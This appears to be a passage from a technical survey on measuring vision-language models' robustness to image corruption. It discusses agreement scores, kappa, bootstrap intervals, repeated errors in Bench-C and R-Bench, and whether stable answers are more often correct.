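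Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, uses a similar scale for ratings of how safe, wealthy or green a street looks. When Street View photographed an unchanged street again, the model's rating shifted by about two-thirds of the average difference between two streets in the same city. About half of this shift came from the scoring itself, which Tan measured by re-encoding the same photograph or changing the order of the questions. This suggests that corruption tests should resize and save the clean images in the same way as the corrupted ones.

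Rescaling can favor unreliable models. If the chance level in the portrait test was 0.5, GPT-5.5 would have a rescaled agreement of 0.94 when the examples change and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have 0.89, although Claude's answers changed less often in both comparisons. This ranking is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the effect of the change. But a user of GPT-5.5 still gets the unstable answers, so the tester should report $R$ next to the rescaled score.

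The rescaled score can also exceed 1. Suppose a model says "two dogs" in 80% of runs on a clean image and "three dogs" in the other 20%. Two clean runs then match 68% of the time ($R = 0.8^2+0.2^2 = 0.68$). If blur makes the model say "two dogs" every time, clean and corrupted answers match 80% of the time, which is more than $R$. The score is also sensitive when $R$ and $C$ are close together, because a small error in either changes it a lot.

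### Cohen's kappa for fixed answer options

If the model chooses from a fixed list of answers, the tester can calculate the chance level from how often it gives each one. Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_k p_k\,q_k,$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of clean and corrupted answers that choose option $k$. It is the rescaled score for exact match with $R$ set to 1. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) and *LAION-C* (2025) use kappa to compare which images people and models classify correctly, which requires labels. For an agreement score, the tester applies it to the answers themselves.

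The next table shows two invented tests with 100 scans each, in which a model reports either a fracture or no fracture.

| | Balanced answers | Skewed answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Fracture" both times | 45 | 0 |
| "No fracture" both times | 45 | 90 |
| "Fracture" becomes "no fracture" | 5 | 5 |
| "No fracture" becomes "fracture" | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance level | 0.50 | 0.905 |
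| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the skewed test, the model's answer was "fracture" for five clean scans and "no fracture" for their corrupted copies. The raw agreement is still 0.90 because the model's answer is almost always "no fracture".

But kappa can be near 0 even when a model's results barely vary. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) ran several models three times on 50 difficult cases and computed kappa on the graded scores. GPT-5 had a mean kappa of 0.64. Claude Opus 4.1 had about 0, which the paper calls poor reproducibility. However, Claude's accuracy was only 1%, so nearly all its scores must have been zero, and any two runs must have received the same score on over 90% of cases. Kappa can't show much about repeatability when scores vary so little between cases. It should be reported with the raw agreement and the distribution of answers.

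### Resampling whole images

The 50 comparisons in the example with 10 images are not independent, because an image that is hard to read when blurred is often hard to read in fog too. The standard error of the 0.90 agreement is 0.10 if all five flips fall on one image and 0.033 if they fall on five different images. Treating the comparisons as independent would give 0.042 in both cases.

For $n$ images with $m$ corruptions each, and an average correlation of $\rho$ between two similarities from the same image, the comparisons are worth about

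$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. MMCBench has 2,000 images with 58 comparisons each. If $\rho$ were 0.3, its 116,000 comparisons would be worth about 6,400. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) has 312,000 scores per run but counts only 500 clusters, one for each image.

A bootstrap accounts for this without an estimate of $\rho$. The tester draws $n$ images at random with replacement, keeps all the comparisons for each, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. This is the percentile bootstrap, which *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found to be the most reliable of the interval methods it tested. The bootstrap still needs a reasonable number of images. If there are 10 images and all the flips are on one of them, about 35% of the draws would miss that image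 and give a perfect score.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) repeats every step of its averaging in each draw. For a rescaled score, this means recalculating $A$, $C$ and $R$ together. When shuffling, the tester must not treat two copies of the same image as unrelated.

To compare two models, the tester should score both on the same drawn images and record the difference. Models often fail on the same images, so the resulting interval for the difference is usually narrower than their separate intervals suggest. In the tests by Jung and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B also flipped on 31 of the 41 images on which GPT-5.5 flipped.

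The tester should also draw related images, such as frames from one video or scans of one patient, as a group. Tan found that streets photographed in the same campaign shared part of their error. In the portrait test, though, treating all versions of one person's face as a group barely changed GPT-5.5's interval.

Resampling images doesn't capture the variation that comes from the choice of corruptions or their random settings. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) repeated a random shuffle of the input with three seeds. On one task, MedGemma-27B's flip rate averaged 52.6% across the seeds but reached 57.8% with one of them.

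### How the choice of images and corruptions changes the score

Suppose corruption changes a model's answer half the time on 100 of 1,000 images and never on the rest. Mean agreement is 0.95. If the tester keeps those 100 images and only 100 of the others, mean agreement drops to 0.75, although the model is the same. MMCBench selected its hard set in this way, and Bench-C also selects images partly by changed predictions. If the model used for selection gives different answers between runs, some of the chosen images will be ones where its answer changed only by chance.

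The source of the images affects the result even without deliberate selection. Jung and colleagues applied the same range of brightness changes to two datasets. With Qwen3-VL-8B, they found a flip for 42.7% of the physics images but only 19.1% of the robot scenes.

Adding easy corruptions raises the score. If five corruptions each have an agreement of 0.70, adding ten at 0.99 raises the average from 0.70 to 0.89. Easy corruptions are common, at least when difficulty is measured by accuracy. On one of the benchmarks used by Saxena and colleagues, between 64% and 90% of the low-severity corruptions lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one point.

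The mix can also change the order of the models. On medical images, Jung and colleagues found flips for the following shares of images.

| Change to the image | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Display contrast | 58.3% | 51.0% |
| Blur | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Slight rotation | 57.3% | 63.0% |

With equal weights, Gemma is slightly more stable, averaging 50.8% to Qwen's 53.3%. If a benchmark included three kinds of rotation with similar results, Qwen would be ahead, at 54.9% to Gemma's 55.7%. Each figure is based on about 200 images, so differences this small could be due to chance, but a ranking would still put one model first.

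Averaging agreement within each category of corruption first, and then across categories, keeps a category from counting more just because it has more variants. For a particular use, it makes more sense to weight corruptions by how often they are likely to occur. A tester should choose the weights before seeing the results and publish the agreement for each corruption, so that readers with different cameras or weather can apply their own weights.

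## Wrong answers that stay the same

Checking whether the answers a model repeats are right requires knowing the correct answers, even if the score is carefully weighted and has a confidence interval. On the benchmark Bench-C, which includes correct answers, nearly half of the agreement between clean and corrupted answers consists of repeated errors. R-Bench's relative robustness is meant to remove such errors from the score.

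### Four groups of answer pairs

Suppose each question has one correct answer and answers are compared by exact match, as in a multiple-choice test. Each pair of answers, one for the clean image and one for the corrupted image, then belongs to one of four groups.

| Clean answer | Corrupted answer | Share of pairs | Counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | $p_{RR}$ | yes |
| Right | Wrong | $p_{RW}$ | no |
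| Wrong | Right | $p_{WR}$ | no |
| Wrong | Wrong | $p_{WW}$ | only if both wrong answers are the same |

Let $r$ be the share of pairs in which the model repeats the same wrong answer. The agreement score is then

$$A=p_{RR}+r,$$

while clean accuracy is $a=p_{RR}+p_{RW}$ and corrupted accuracy is $a'=p_{RR}+p_{WR}$. The rest of the last group, $p_{WW}-r$, consists of pairs in which one wrong answer replaces another. This can't happen with yes-or-no questions, where there is only one wrong answer, so every flip on such a question changes whether the model is right.

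### What agreement implies about accuracy

The difference between the two accuracies is $a-a'=p_{RW}-p_{WR}$. Both of these groups consist of flips, and all flips together make up $1-A$ of the pairs. Therefore

$$|a-a'|\le 1-A.$$

If a model has an agreement score of 0.90, the corruption can raise or lower its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The score limits only this change, so models with the same agreement can have very different accuracy, as the two invented models below do.

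| Per 100 answer pairs | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 87 | 21 |
| Right, then wrong | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong, then right | 2 | 2 |
| Same wrong answer | 3 | 69 |
| Two different wrong answers | 2 | 4 |
| Agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Clean accuracy | 93% | 25% |
| Corrupted accuracy | 89% | 23% |

If the questions have four options, the weak model does no better than guessing.

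The limit is one side of a triangle inequality. Take three lists: the clean answers, the corrupted answers and the correct answers. Define the distance between two lists as the share of questions on which they differ. The three distances are $1-A$, $1-a$ and $1-a'$, and none of them can be larger than the sum of the other two. This gives the limit above and also the earlier one, that agreement and corrupted accuracy differ by at most the share of wrong clean answers. It also gives a third:

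$$1-A\le(1-a)+(1-a').$$

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove this third limit for two separately trained models that classify the same images. Disagreement between such models is called churn. They add that two imperfect models can agree on every image, right or wrong. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, give an example in which models with accuracies of 90% and 91% may disagree on as few as 1% or as many as 19% of cases. The same arithmetic applies to one model on clean and corrupted images, so with those accuracies its agreement could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99.

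A tester without labels can use the third limit to draw a conclusion about error rates from low agreement, but not from high agreement. If 30% of the answers flip, the error rates on clean and corrupted images add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is 15% or more.

These limits hold only when the comparison function and the grader apply the same standard. If the comparison function ignores lost detail but the grader does not, blur that makes every answer vaguer can reduce accuracy to zero while agreement stays at 1. Two captions can also differ and both be right. For free-form answers, the limits are therefore rough guides at best.

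### Repeated errors in Bench-C

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, built Bench-C because they thought that most questions in existing tests reveal little about robustness. Models give the same answers to these questions whatever happens to the image, sometimes because the wording gives the answer away. Sui and colleagues started with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, covering charts, maps, street scenes and spatial puzzles, among other things. They applied 19 corruptions at five severity levels and had three small models answer. For each corruption, they measured how much a model's answers varied across the five levels:

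$$G=\frac{1-\sum_k \pi_k^2}{1-1/K},$$

where $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of levels at which the model chose option $k$. If the model gives the same answer at all five levels, $G$ is 0. If it chooses one of four options three times and another twice, $G$ is 0.64.

Sui and colleagues averaged $G$ over the corruptions and the three models and discarded every question with an average of zero. They ranked the rest by this average plus a measure of how much each question differed from those already chosen, and kept the ones with above-average scores. That left 849 questions, about a fifth of the pool, and 80,655 corrupted versions of their images. The overall results also weight each question by its average $G$, so the questions with the least stable answers count most.

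The paper's 2026 revision, which has a new title, sorts the answers of 13 models into the four groups. The average shares are as follows.

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 39.91% |
| Right, then wrong | 12.04% |
| Wrong, then right | 4.82% |
| Wrong both times | 43.23% |

Mean accuracy is therefore about 52% on clean images and about 45% on corrupted ones. The revision also gives each model's consistency, the share of its answers on corrupted images that match its answers on the clean versions, which averages about 76%. Answers that are right on both versions account for 40 of these 76 percentage points, so the other 36, nearly half of all agreement, must be repeated wrong answers. Sui and colleagues do not report the 36-point figure. It is calculated here from their group shares and consistency results, assuming that both averages weight the questions in the same way.

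In the same calculation, about 24% of the answers changed. Of these 24 percentage points, 12 were changes from right to wrong, 5 from wrong to right, and 7 from one wrong answer to another. All of these changes lower the agreement score, but only about half of them replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Mean accuracy fell by 7 points, though it could have fallen by as much as 24 with the same agreement score.

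The difference can be even larger in single tests. The mildest elastic transform turned 69 of Falcon2-VLM's wrong answers right and 66 of its right answers wrong, so the model's accuracy rose by 0.4 points. At least 135 of its 849 answers changed, so its unweighted agreement was at most 84%.

Emu3-Chat shows how a weak model can score well on agreement. It has the lowest clean accuracy of the 13 models, 35.2%, but the third-highest consistency, 79.6%. Its accuracy falls to 31.1% on corrupted images, so it answered both versions correctly in at most 31.1% of pairs. Repeated wrong answers must make up at least 48.5% of all pairs, or about three-fifths of its agreement. Qwen2.5-VL loses the most accuracy of any model, 11.5 points, but still answers 55.2% of questions correctly on corrupted images.

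Sui and colleagues observe that more accurate models tend to be more fragile, and suggest that these models rely on finer details, which blur and similar damage destroy. This may be true, but part of the pattern arises because a weak model has little accuracy to lose, as with MiniGPT-4 earlier. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and points lost is 0.86. It drops to 0.55 when the loss is measured as a share of clean accuracy.

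*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors in which text-only language models give the same wrong answer each time they respond to a question. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. All four types of error detection in the study had trouble detecting them, including types that do not rely on consistency.

The share of repeated errors would probably be lower on an ordinary test, because Sui and colleagues removed questions with stable answers, including many that models answer correctly with or without corruption. This probably also explains why right answers in Bench-C are hardly more stable than wrong ones. By the calculation above, models kept about 77% of their right answers and 76% of their wrong ones. In contrast, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* that stable answers were far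 more likely to be right.

The selection also has a gap, because it compares the corrupted answers with each other but not with the clean answer. If the mildest fog changes a right answer to a wrong one, and the answer stays the same under heavier fog, $G$ for fog is zero. If every corruption had this effect on all three small models, Sui and colleagues would have counted the question as stable and discarded it.

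### Unchanged answers can lose probability

A multiple-choice model gives each option a probability and answers with the highest. The answer can therefore stay the same while its probability drops from 0.90 to 0.60, a change that exact match misses entirely. Sui and colleagues designed the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) to detect such changes. It uses two quantities. The first is the normalized entropy of the probabilities $p_k$,

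$$S=\frac{-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K},$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all options are equally likely. The second is the calibration error $C=|z-\max_k p_k|$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This error is small when the model is confident and right, or wrong but unsure. If $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ are the changes from the clean to the corrupted image, then

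$$\text{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a lower calibration error. The second penalizes a model that becomes more certain while its calibration gets worse, and the third a model that becomes less certain while its calibration improves.

The next table applies the formula to four invented cases in which the model gives the same answer to both images. Each case has four answer options, and the other three share the remaining probability equally.

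| Repeated answer | Probability, clean | Probability, corrupted | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Exact match gives all four cases full credit. RAS gives them different scores, and the differences mostly make sense. But in the second row, the third term halves the reward for becoming less sure of a wrong answer. This is hard to justify, because it is reasonable to be less sure when the image is damaged.

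Changes of this kind also occur in real answers. With mPLUG-Owl3 and the heaviest snow, RAS ranged from −0.128 to 0.071 among questions on which the prediction did not flip. Sui and colleagues looked at 28 model-corruption pairs in which the mildest level of corruption raised accuracy. RAS was negative in all 28, so they regard these gains as mostly accidental.

But RAS, like agreement, measures change. A model that repeats an answer with the same confidence scores 0, whether the answer is right or wrong. Emu3-Chat, the least accurate of the 13 models, ranks second on RAS, and Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate, ranks last. The rankings by RAS and by loss of accuracy have a correlation of 0.96, although Sui and colleagues write that the two measures are not highly consistent. RAS is more useful for examining individual answers than for ranking models. It also requires the correct answers and the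 probability of each option, and many commercial services don't provide those probabilities.

More simply, the same paper also computes the score separately for questions the model answered correctly on the clean image and questions it got wrong. Most models have a RAS near zero or below on the questions they got wrong, while Idefics3 has a positive one under every corruption. Sui and colleagues attribute this to instability, since Idefics3 does badly on the questions it first answered correctly. Splitting an agreement score this way would show how much of the agreement comes from repeated errors.

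### R-Bench and relative robustness

Li and colleagues rejected agreement scores in 2024 because they give a model credit for repeating its errors. They raised this objection to two earlier studies. One was MMCBench by Zhang and colleagues, who had warned of the problem themselves, using the image generator Lafite as their example.

A different comparison function would not help with multiple-choice questions. Sui and colleagues show that if all mismatched options have about the same similarity $c$, the average similarity to the correct option is $(1-c)\times\text{accuracy}+c$, which ranks models exactly as accuracy does. Likewise, the average similarity to the clean answer is $(1-c)A+c$, where $A$ is the agreement rate, and a wrong answer repeated on the corrupted image still gets full credit.

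With $y$ as the reference answer, the absolute and relative robustness that Li and colleagues use instead, introduced earlier with the three dogs, are

$$R_{\text{abs}}=s\big(y,\,f(T(x),q)\big),\qquad R_{\text{rel}}=s\big(y,\,f(x,q)\big)\cdot s\big(f(x,q),\,f(T(x),q)\big).$$

A wrong answer on the clean image adds nothing to a model's relative robustness score, no matter how often the model repeats it on corrupted images. Li and colleagues included this second measure because a strong model can lose a lot of accuracy and still have a high absolute score. R-Bench's final ranking is based on the average of the two scores.

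The benchmark has 33 corruptions, which arise at different stages between the scene and the model. They include poor light, a dirty or shaking lens, sensor noise, compression, lost data and excessive sharpening. Li and colleagues physically recreated the damage that arises before or during the shot, rather than relying on software. They photographed a scene with a camera on a small wheeled robot, then again with, for example, something blocking the lens. The questions are split equally between multiple-choice, short-answer and captioning.

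Li and colleagues used a GPT model to help score the answers. For multiple-choice questions, they used it only when the tested model had not simply named an option, and the score was 0 or 1. The GPT model graded short answers and captions from 0 to 1 for completeness, precision and relevance, and for captions it also checked how well they covered each point in the reference. Li and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times and averaged the results. They chose this method over word-based measures such as BLEU because those can give a fuller answer a lower score.

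They tested 20 models. The table gives the overall scores of eight of them, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.635 (1) | 0.491 (1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.572 (2) | 0.430 (4) |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 0.564 (4) | 0.440 (2) |
| MiniCPM | 0.541 (8) | 0.368 (17) |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.538 (10) | 0.425 (5) |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.531 (11) | 0.436 (3) |
| InstructBLIP | 0.461 (19) | 0.386 (14) |
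| VisualGLM | 0.420 (20) | 0.260 (20) |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.81. Some of the changes in rank look bigger than they are, because the models in the middle have similar scores. On absolute robustness, for instance, only 1.4 points separate mPLUG-Owl3 in 11th place from the model in seventh. The difference between mPLUG-Owl3 and MiniCPM is more substantial, as MiniCPM is 1 point ahead on absolute robustness but almost 7 points behind on relative robustness.

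The multiple-choice results help explain this. Because each score is 0 or 1, relative robustness is $p_{RR}$, the share of questions that the model answers correctly both times. Absolute robustness is $p_{RR}+p_{WR}$, so the difference between them is the share of answers that went from wrong to right. Averaged over the three strengths of corruption, mPLUG-Owl3 has 64% absolute and 58% relative robustness, while MiniCPM has 64% and 50%. Taken literally, these scores mean that 14% of MiniCPM's answers were wrong on the clean image and right on the corrupted one.

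That would be surprisingly many, because the average in Bench-C, on questions chosen for their unstable answers, is under 5%. The judge may sometimes have marked two correct replies as different because MiniCPM phrased them differently. If so, MiniCPM's low relative rank is partly due to its wording. The published scores do not show which explanation is right.

Captions have little influence on the overall relative ranking because their scores are low. In a test with five people, their captions of corrupted images averaged only 0.425, barely above GPT-4o's 0.414, so even a good caption gets less than half of the maximum score. The relative score multiplies this by another fraction, which puts captions between 0.15 and 0.28, compared with 0.36 to 0.75 for multiple-choice questions.

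### What the product leaves mixed together

Multiplying by the correctness of the clean answer removes the credit for repeated errors. In the earlier table of two invented models, both have an agreement score of 0.90, but relative robustness is 0.87 for the strong model and 0.21 for the weak one. The model in the MM-R³ tests that described an office as a living room four times would also have received no credit for that answer.

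But one number now stands for both ability and stability. Here are two more invented models, again with 100 multiple-choice questions.

| | Accurate but unstable | Less accurate but stable |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 90 | 60 |
| Still right on the corrupted image | 55 | 55 |
| Relative robustness | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Share of right answers kept | 61% | 92% |

The first model loses 35 right answers when the images are corrupted, and the second loses only 5. Someone who can control image quality, say by cleaning the lens, should probably choose the first. If the images will always be poor, the two are about equally good. Relative robustness doesn't show which to choose. R-Bench's main results table gives the product without either of its factors.

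Reporting clean accuracy and the share of right answers kept, $p_{RR}/(p_{RR}+p_{RW})$, separately would be clearer. In Bench-C, the averages are 52% and 77%. The second number also has a weakness, because it is calculated from different questions for each model. A weak model may be right only on the easiest questions, where corruption does little harm. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing two models on questions both answered correctly on clean images.

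Both the product and the two separate numbers require someone to know the right answers, which gives up the main advantage of an agreement score. Checking the answers may take less work than it seems, though. With exact match, a person only has to mark each clean answer as right or wrong, and a program can then compare the corrupted answers with it. With 29 corruptions, the person makes one check per image instead of 30, and a specialist can check a model's answer faster than write a full reference caption. A random sample of a few hundred images would be enough for a rough estimate of clean accuracy.

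*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) and the revised Bench-C paper use "relative robustness" differently, to mean corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. For the Bench-C averages, this ratio is 0.86, whereas Li and colleagues' product is 0.40. In the ratio, a corrected answer offsets a lost one, but the product gives no credit for corrected answers.

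Researchers who use R-Bench do not always report relative robustness. *Robust-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to describe the damage to an image and reason about its effects before answering. Its stated aim is to bring the answer for a damaged image close to the original model's answer for the clean one, which the trained model could do by repeating the original model's error. On R-Bench, however, the paper reports only correctness on corrupted images. *Robust-U1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports only correctness on corrupted images, for a model that first restores the damaged image and then uses both versions.

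Without clean scores, readers can't easily tell how much of an improvement comes from robustness. Robust-U1 is based on the model BAGEL. On multiple-choice questions, it beats BAGEL by 2 points under the lightest corruption and by 10 under the heaviest, as one would expect if it handles corruption better. On captions, it leads by 36 points under the lightest corruption and 34 under the heaviest. Such a large lead on lightly corrupted images suggests that most of the lead comes from Robust-U1 writing captions that the judge scores higher at any level of corruption.

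## When a stable answer is more likely to be right

A stable answer may be more likely to be right, though the repeated errors in Bench-C show that it can still be wrong. If stability does raise the odds, a tester without labels could have a person check only the answers that change. There is good evidence that it does when the answers come from one model and the image changes are mild. Stability is a less reliable guide for choosing between models.

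### Stable and unstable answers from one model

Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered copies of each image. They shifted the image sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, padded or cropped its edges by the same amounts, shrank it by a tenth, rotated it by 30 degrees, or printed short text on it, such as "You must answer 'I don't know'". An answer is visually stable if none of these copies changes it. The table shows how often answers changed on NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 seemingly simple questions about photographs.

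| Model | Answers that flip | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% |

The figures for Gemini and GPT-4o come from only the first 560 images. GPT-4o's 93% is almost entirely due to the printed texts, since shifting the image changed its answer for only 19% of images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B behaved similarly on three other datasets, which cover documents, text in photographs and general scenes. Between 34% and 38% of the images in those datasets had at least one flip.

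On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was 88% on the visually stable answers, which made up 71% of the total. If $u$ is its accuracy on the other 29%, then

$$0.787 = 0.71\times 0.88 + 0.29\,u,$$

so $u$ is about 0.56. Per 100 questions, this gives the following split.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 62.5 | 8.5 | 71 |
| Unstable | 16.2 | 12.8 | 29 |
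| All | 78.7 | 21.3 | 100 |

A person who checked only the unstable answers would find 60% of the errors by looking at 29% of the answers. They would miss the other 40% of the errors, which are stable.

The 71% doesn't quite match the earlier table, where 36% of images had a flip, so 64% should be stable. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If 64% is correct, accuracy on the unstable answers would be 62% and stable answers would make up 36% of the errors, so the conclusion is much the same.

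In this test, stable answers have roughly twice the odds of being right as answers overall, 7.3 to 1 compared with 3.7 to 1. With the same doubling, a weaker model that was right only 30% of the time would still be wrong on most of its stable answers, since only about 46% of them would be right. The doubling may also not hold on other tests. In Bench-C, whose questions were chosen for unstable answers, right and wrong answers stayed the same under corruption about equally often.

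A stricter test catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Rosenfeld and colleagues also reworded each question and translated it into other languages. Only 43% of the answers stayed the same under all of these changes and the visual ones, and 91% of those were right. By the same calculation, the share of errors that remain stable drops from 40% to 18%, but half of the right answers count as unstable.

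### What stability adds to confidence

Visual stability correlated at 0.76 with the model's confidence in its answer, so the two measures overlap a great deal. Stability under rewording correlated at only 0.28 with confidence. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) likewise found that many of BLIP's answers stayed the same when the question was reworded, even though the model's confidence in them was low. Rewording therefore seems to measure something that confidence misses. Answers stable under rewording were still right less often than visually stable ones, 85% of the time compared with 88%.

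Stability is most useful when a service doesn't reveal the model's confidence, or when that confidence is unreliable. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to predict which of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were right from the stability of smaller open models on the same questions. Of the answers their predictor selected, 92% were right, and these made up 40% of all Gemini's right answers. Selecting answers by Gemini's confidence, with the same share correct, found only 21%.

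Gemini was already right 82% of the time, so the predictor reduced the error rate from 18% to 8% on about 36% of the questions. This is a useful gain, but the method needs labels. The predictor is a linear classifier, and its training data included whether Gemini was right on three-quarters of the questions. The comparison also favors the predictor, because it combines several models with weights fitted to the task, while Gemini's confidence is a single unadjusted number. A classifier trained on the small models' confidence would have been a fairer comparison.

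A larger comparison suggests that changing the image is not an especially good way to find errors. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared methods of estimating uncertainty on twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. One method, VL-Uncertainty, blurs the image, rewords the question and measures how widely the answers vary. They measured each method's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. They also measured how many questions a model could answer if it declined the most uncertain ones to keep its error rate on the rest at or below 20%.

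| Method | Runs per question | AUROC | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur and rewording, 10 versions | 11 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Semantic entropy, 10 random samples | 11 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Model judges its own answer | 2 | 0.71 | 45% |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 random samples | 11 | 0.74 | 46% |

Kernel language entropy is a version of semantic entropy that uses graded similarities instead of fixed groups. Blurring and rewording did no better overall than asking the same question repeatedly with some randomness: they were slightly worse for short answers and slightly better for long ones. The advantage from blurring in the original VL-Uncertainty experiments, which were much smaller, may therefore not generalize.

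Treating an unstable answer in the NaturalBench test as a warning that the answer is wrong gives an AUROC of about 0.70, close to the results in the table, although the models and questions differ. A perfect method would let the twelve models answer about 76% of the questions, and none of the methods comes near this. Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap to confidently wrong answers, which no method ranks as uncertain.

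### Mild changes and heavy corruption

Rosenfeld and colleagues made changes that leave almost everything in the image visible. Even the blur in the twelve-model comparison was light, with a radius of at most 1.4. Heavy fog could make a small sign illegible, so a model that read it correctly on the clean image may no longer give the right answer, while a model that guessed from the question would keep its answer. The relation between stability and correctness could then weaken or even reverse, and these tests do not show how severe the corruption would have to be for that to happen.

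Some of the 27 changes are also not harmless for every question. A 30-degree rotation can change which object is at the top left, and a printed instruction tests whether the model obeys text in the image. When the answer flips in such cases, we learn little about whether the clean answer was right.

The 88% may also depend on the design of NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that have different answers. A model that ignores the image can be right on only one of them. On a test where the wording gives the answer away, a model can ignore the image and still give answers that are both stable and right, so high accuracy among stable answers would be weaker evidence of good vision. The paper reports accuracy by stability only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, so we can't tell how much the benchmark's design affects the result.

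### Effective invariance for image classifiers

Researchers have studied the same relation on a larger scale for image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed a measure called effective invariance. Let $\hat p$ be the classifier's confidence in its label for an image, and $\hat p_t$ its confidence in its label for a transformed copy. Then

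$$\text{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t} & \text{if the labels are the same}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The measure counts exact matches between a classifier's labels for the clean and corrupted images, weighting each match by confidence. Two matching labels with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 score 0.79, while two with confidences of 0.4 and 0.3 score 0.35. The classifier's score is the average over all images.

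Deng and colleagues tested 150 ImageNet classifiers on the usual validation set and seven others, including sketches, artworks and blurred photographs. They rotated each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and separately removed its color. Across models, the correlation between effective invariance to rotation and rescaled accuracy was above 0.91 on the main test sets. For color, it was above 0.84. On two very hard sets, where more than half of the classifiers were less than 20% accurate, the rank correlation fell as low as 0.70.

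Taking the model's confidence into account improved the measure. Agreement on labels alone tracked accuracy well on the validation set but less well on unfamiliar images. A distance between the two full lists of probabilities did far worse. A good distance measure should correlate negatively with accuracy. This one did on the validation set (−0.86), but on three other sets its correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.13.

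In a second experiment, closer to corruption testing, Deng and colleagues compared the accuracy and effective invariance of six classifiers across the test sets of ImageNet-C. The correlation was above 0.90 for each classifier, so comparing a classifier's answers on foggy photographs and rotated copies of them gives some idea of its accuracy in fog, even without clean copies. But estimating accuracy from the score still requires labels for some test sets, to establish which score goes with which accuracy.

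The relation between agreement and accuracy can fail when training targets the change used in the test. Deng and colleagues caution that networks designed to ignore rotation may not follow it, and classifiers trained on heavily altered images did not follow the trend on one of the hard sets. A vision-language model trained on many blurred images could have high agreement under blur without being more accurate in general.

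### Agreement between different models

Another method uses agreement between two models on the same image, instead of one model's agreement with itself. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same label, both on ordinary images and on shifted ones, such as foggy copies or photographs from another source. After a rescaling, the agreement of the pairs often fell on a straight line, and the accuracy of the individual networks fell on nearly the same line:

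$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})+b.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The tester finds $a$ and $b$ without labels, from the agreement of the pairs, and then inserts each model's accuracy on ordinary images, which must be measured with labels.

For fog on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the agreement line has $a=0.870$ and $b=-0.239$. A network with 95% accuracy on ordinary images should therefore have about 88% accuracy on foggy ones. The line fitted to the networks' real accuracies gives 87%.

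A refined version of the method missed the true accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points for fog and 1.3 for snow. Using the agreement between models directly as the estimate was off by 3.5 points for fog and 2.6 for snow. On satellite images, the direct estimate was off by 9 points and the refined method by 1.3.

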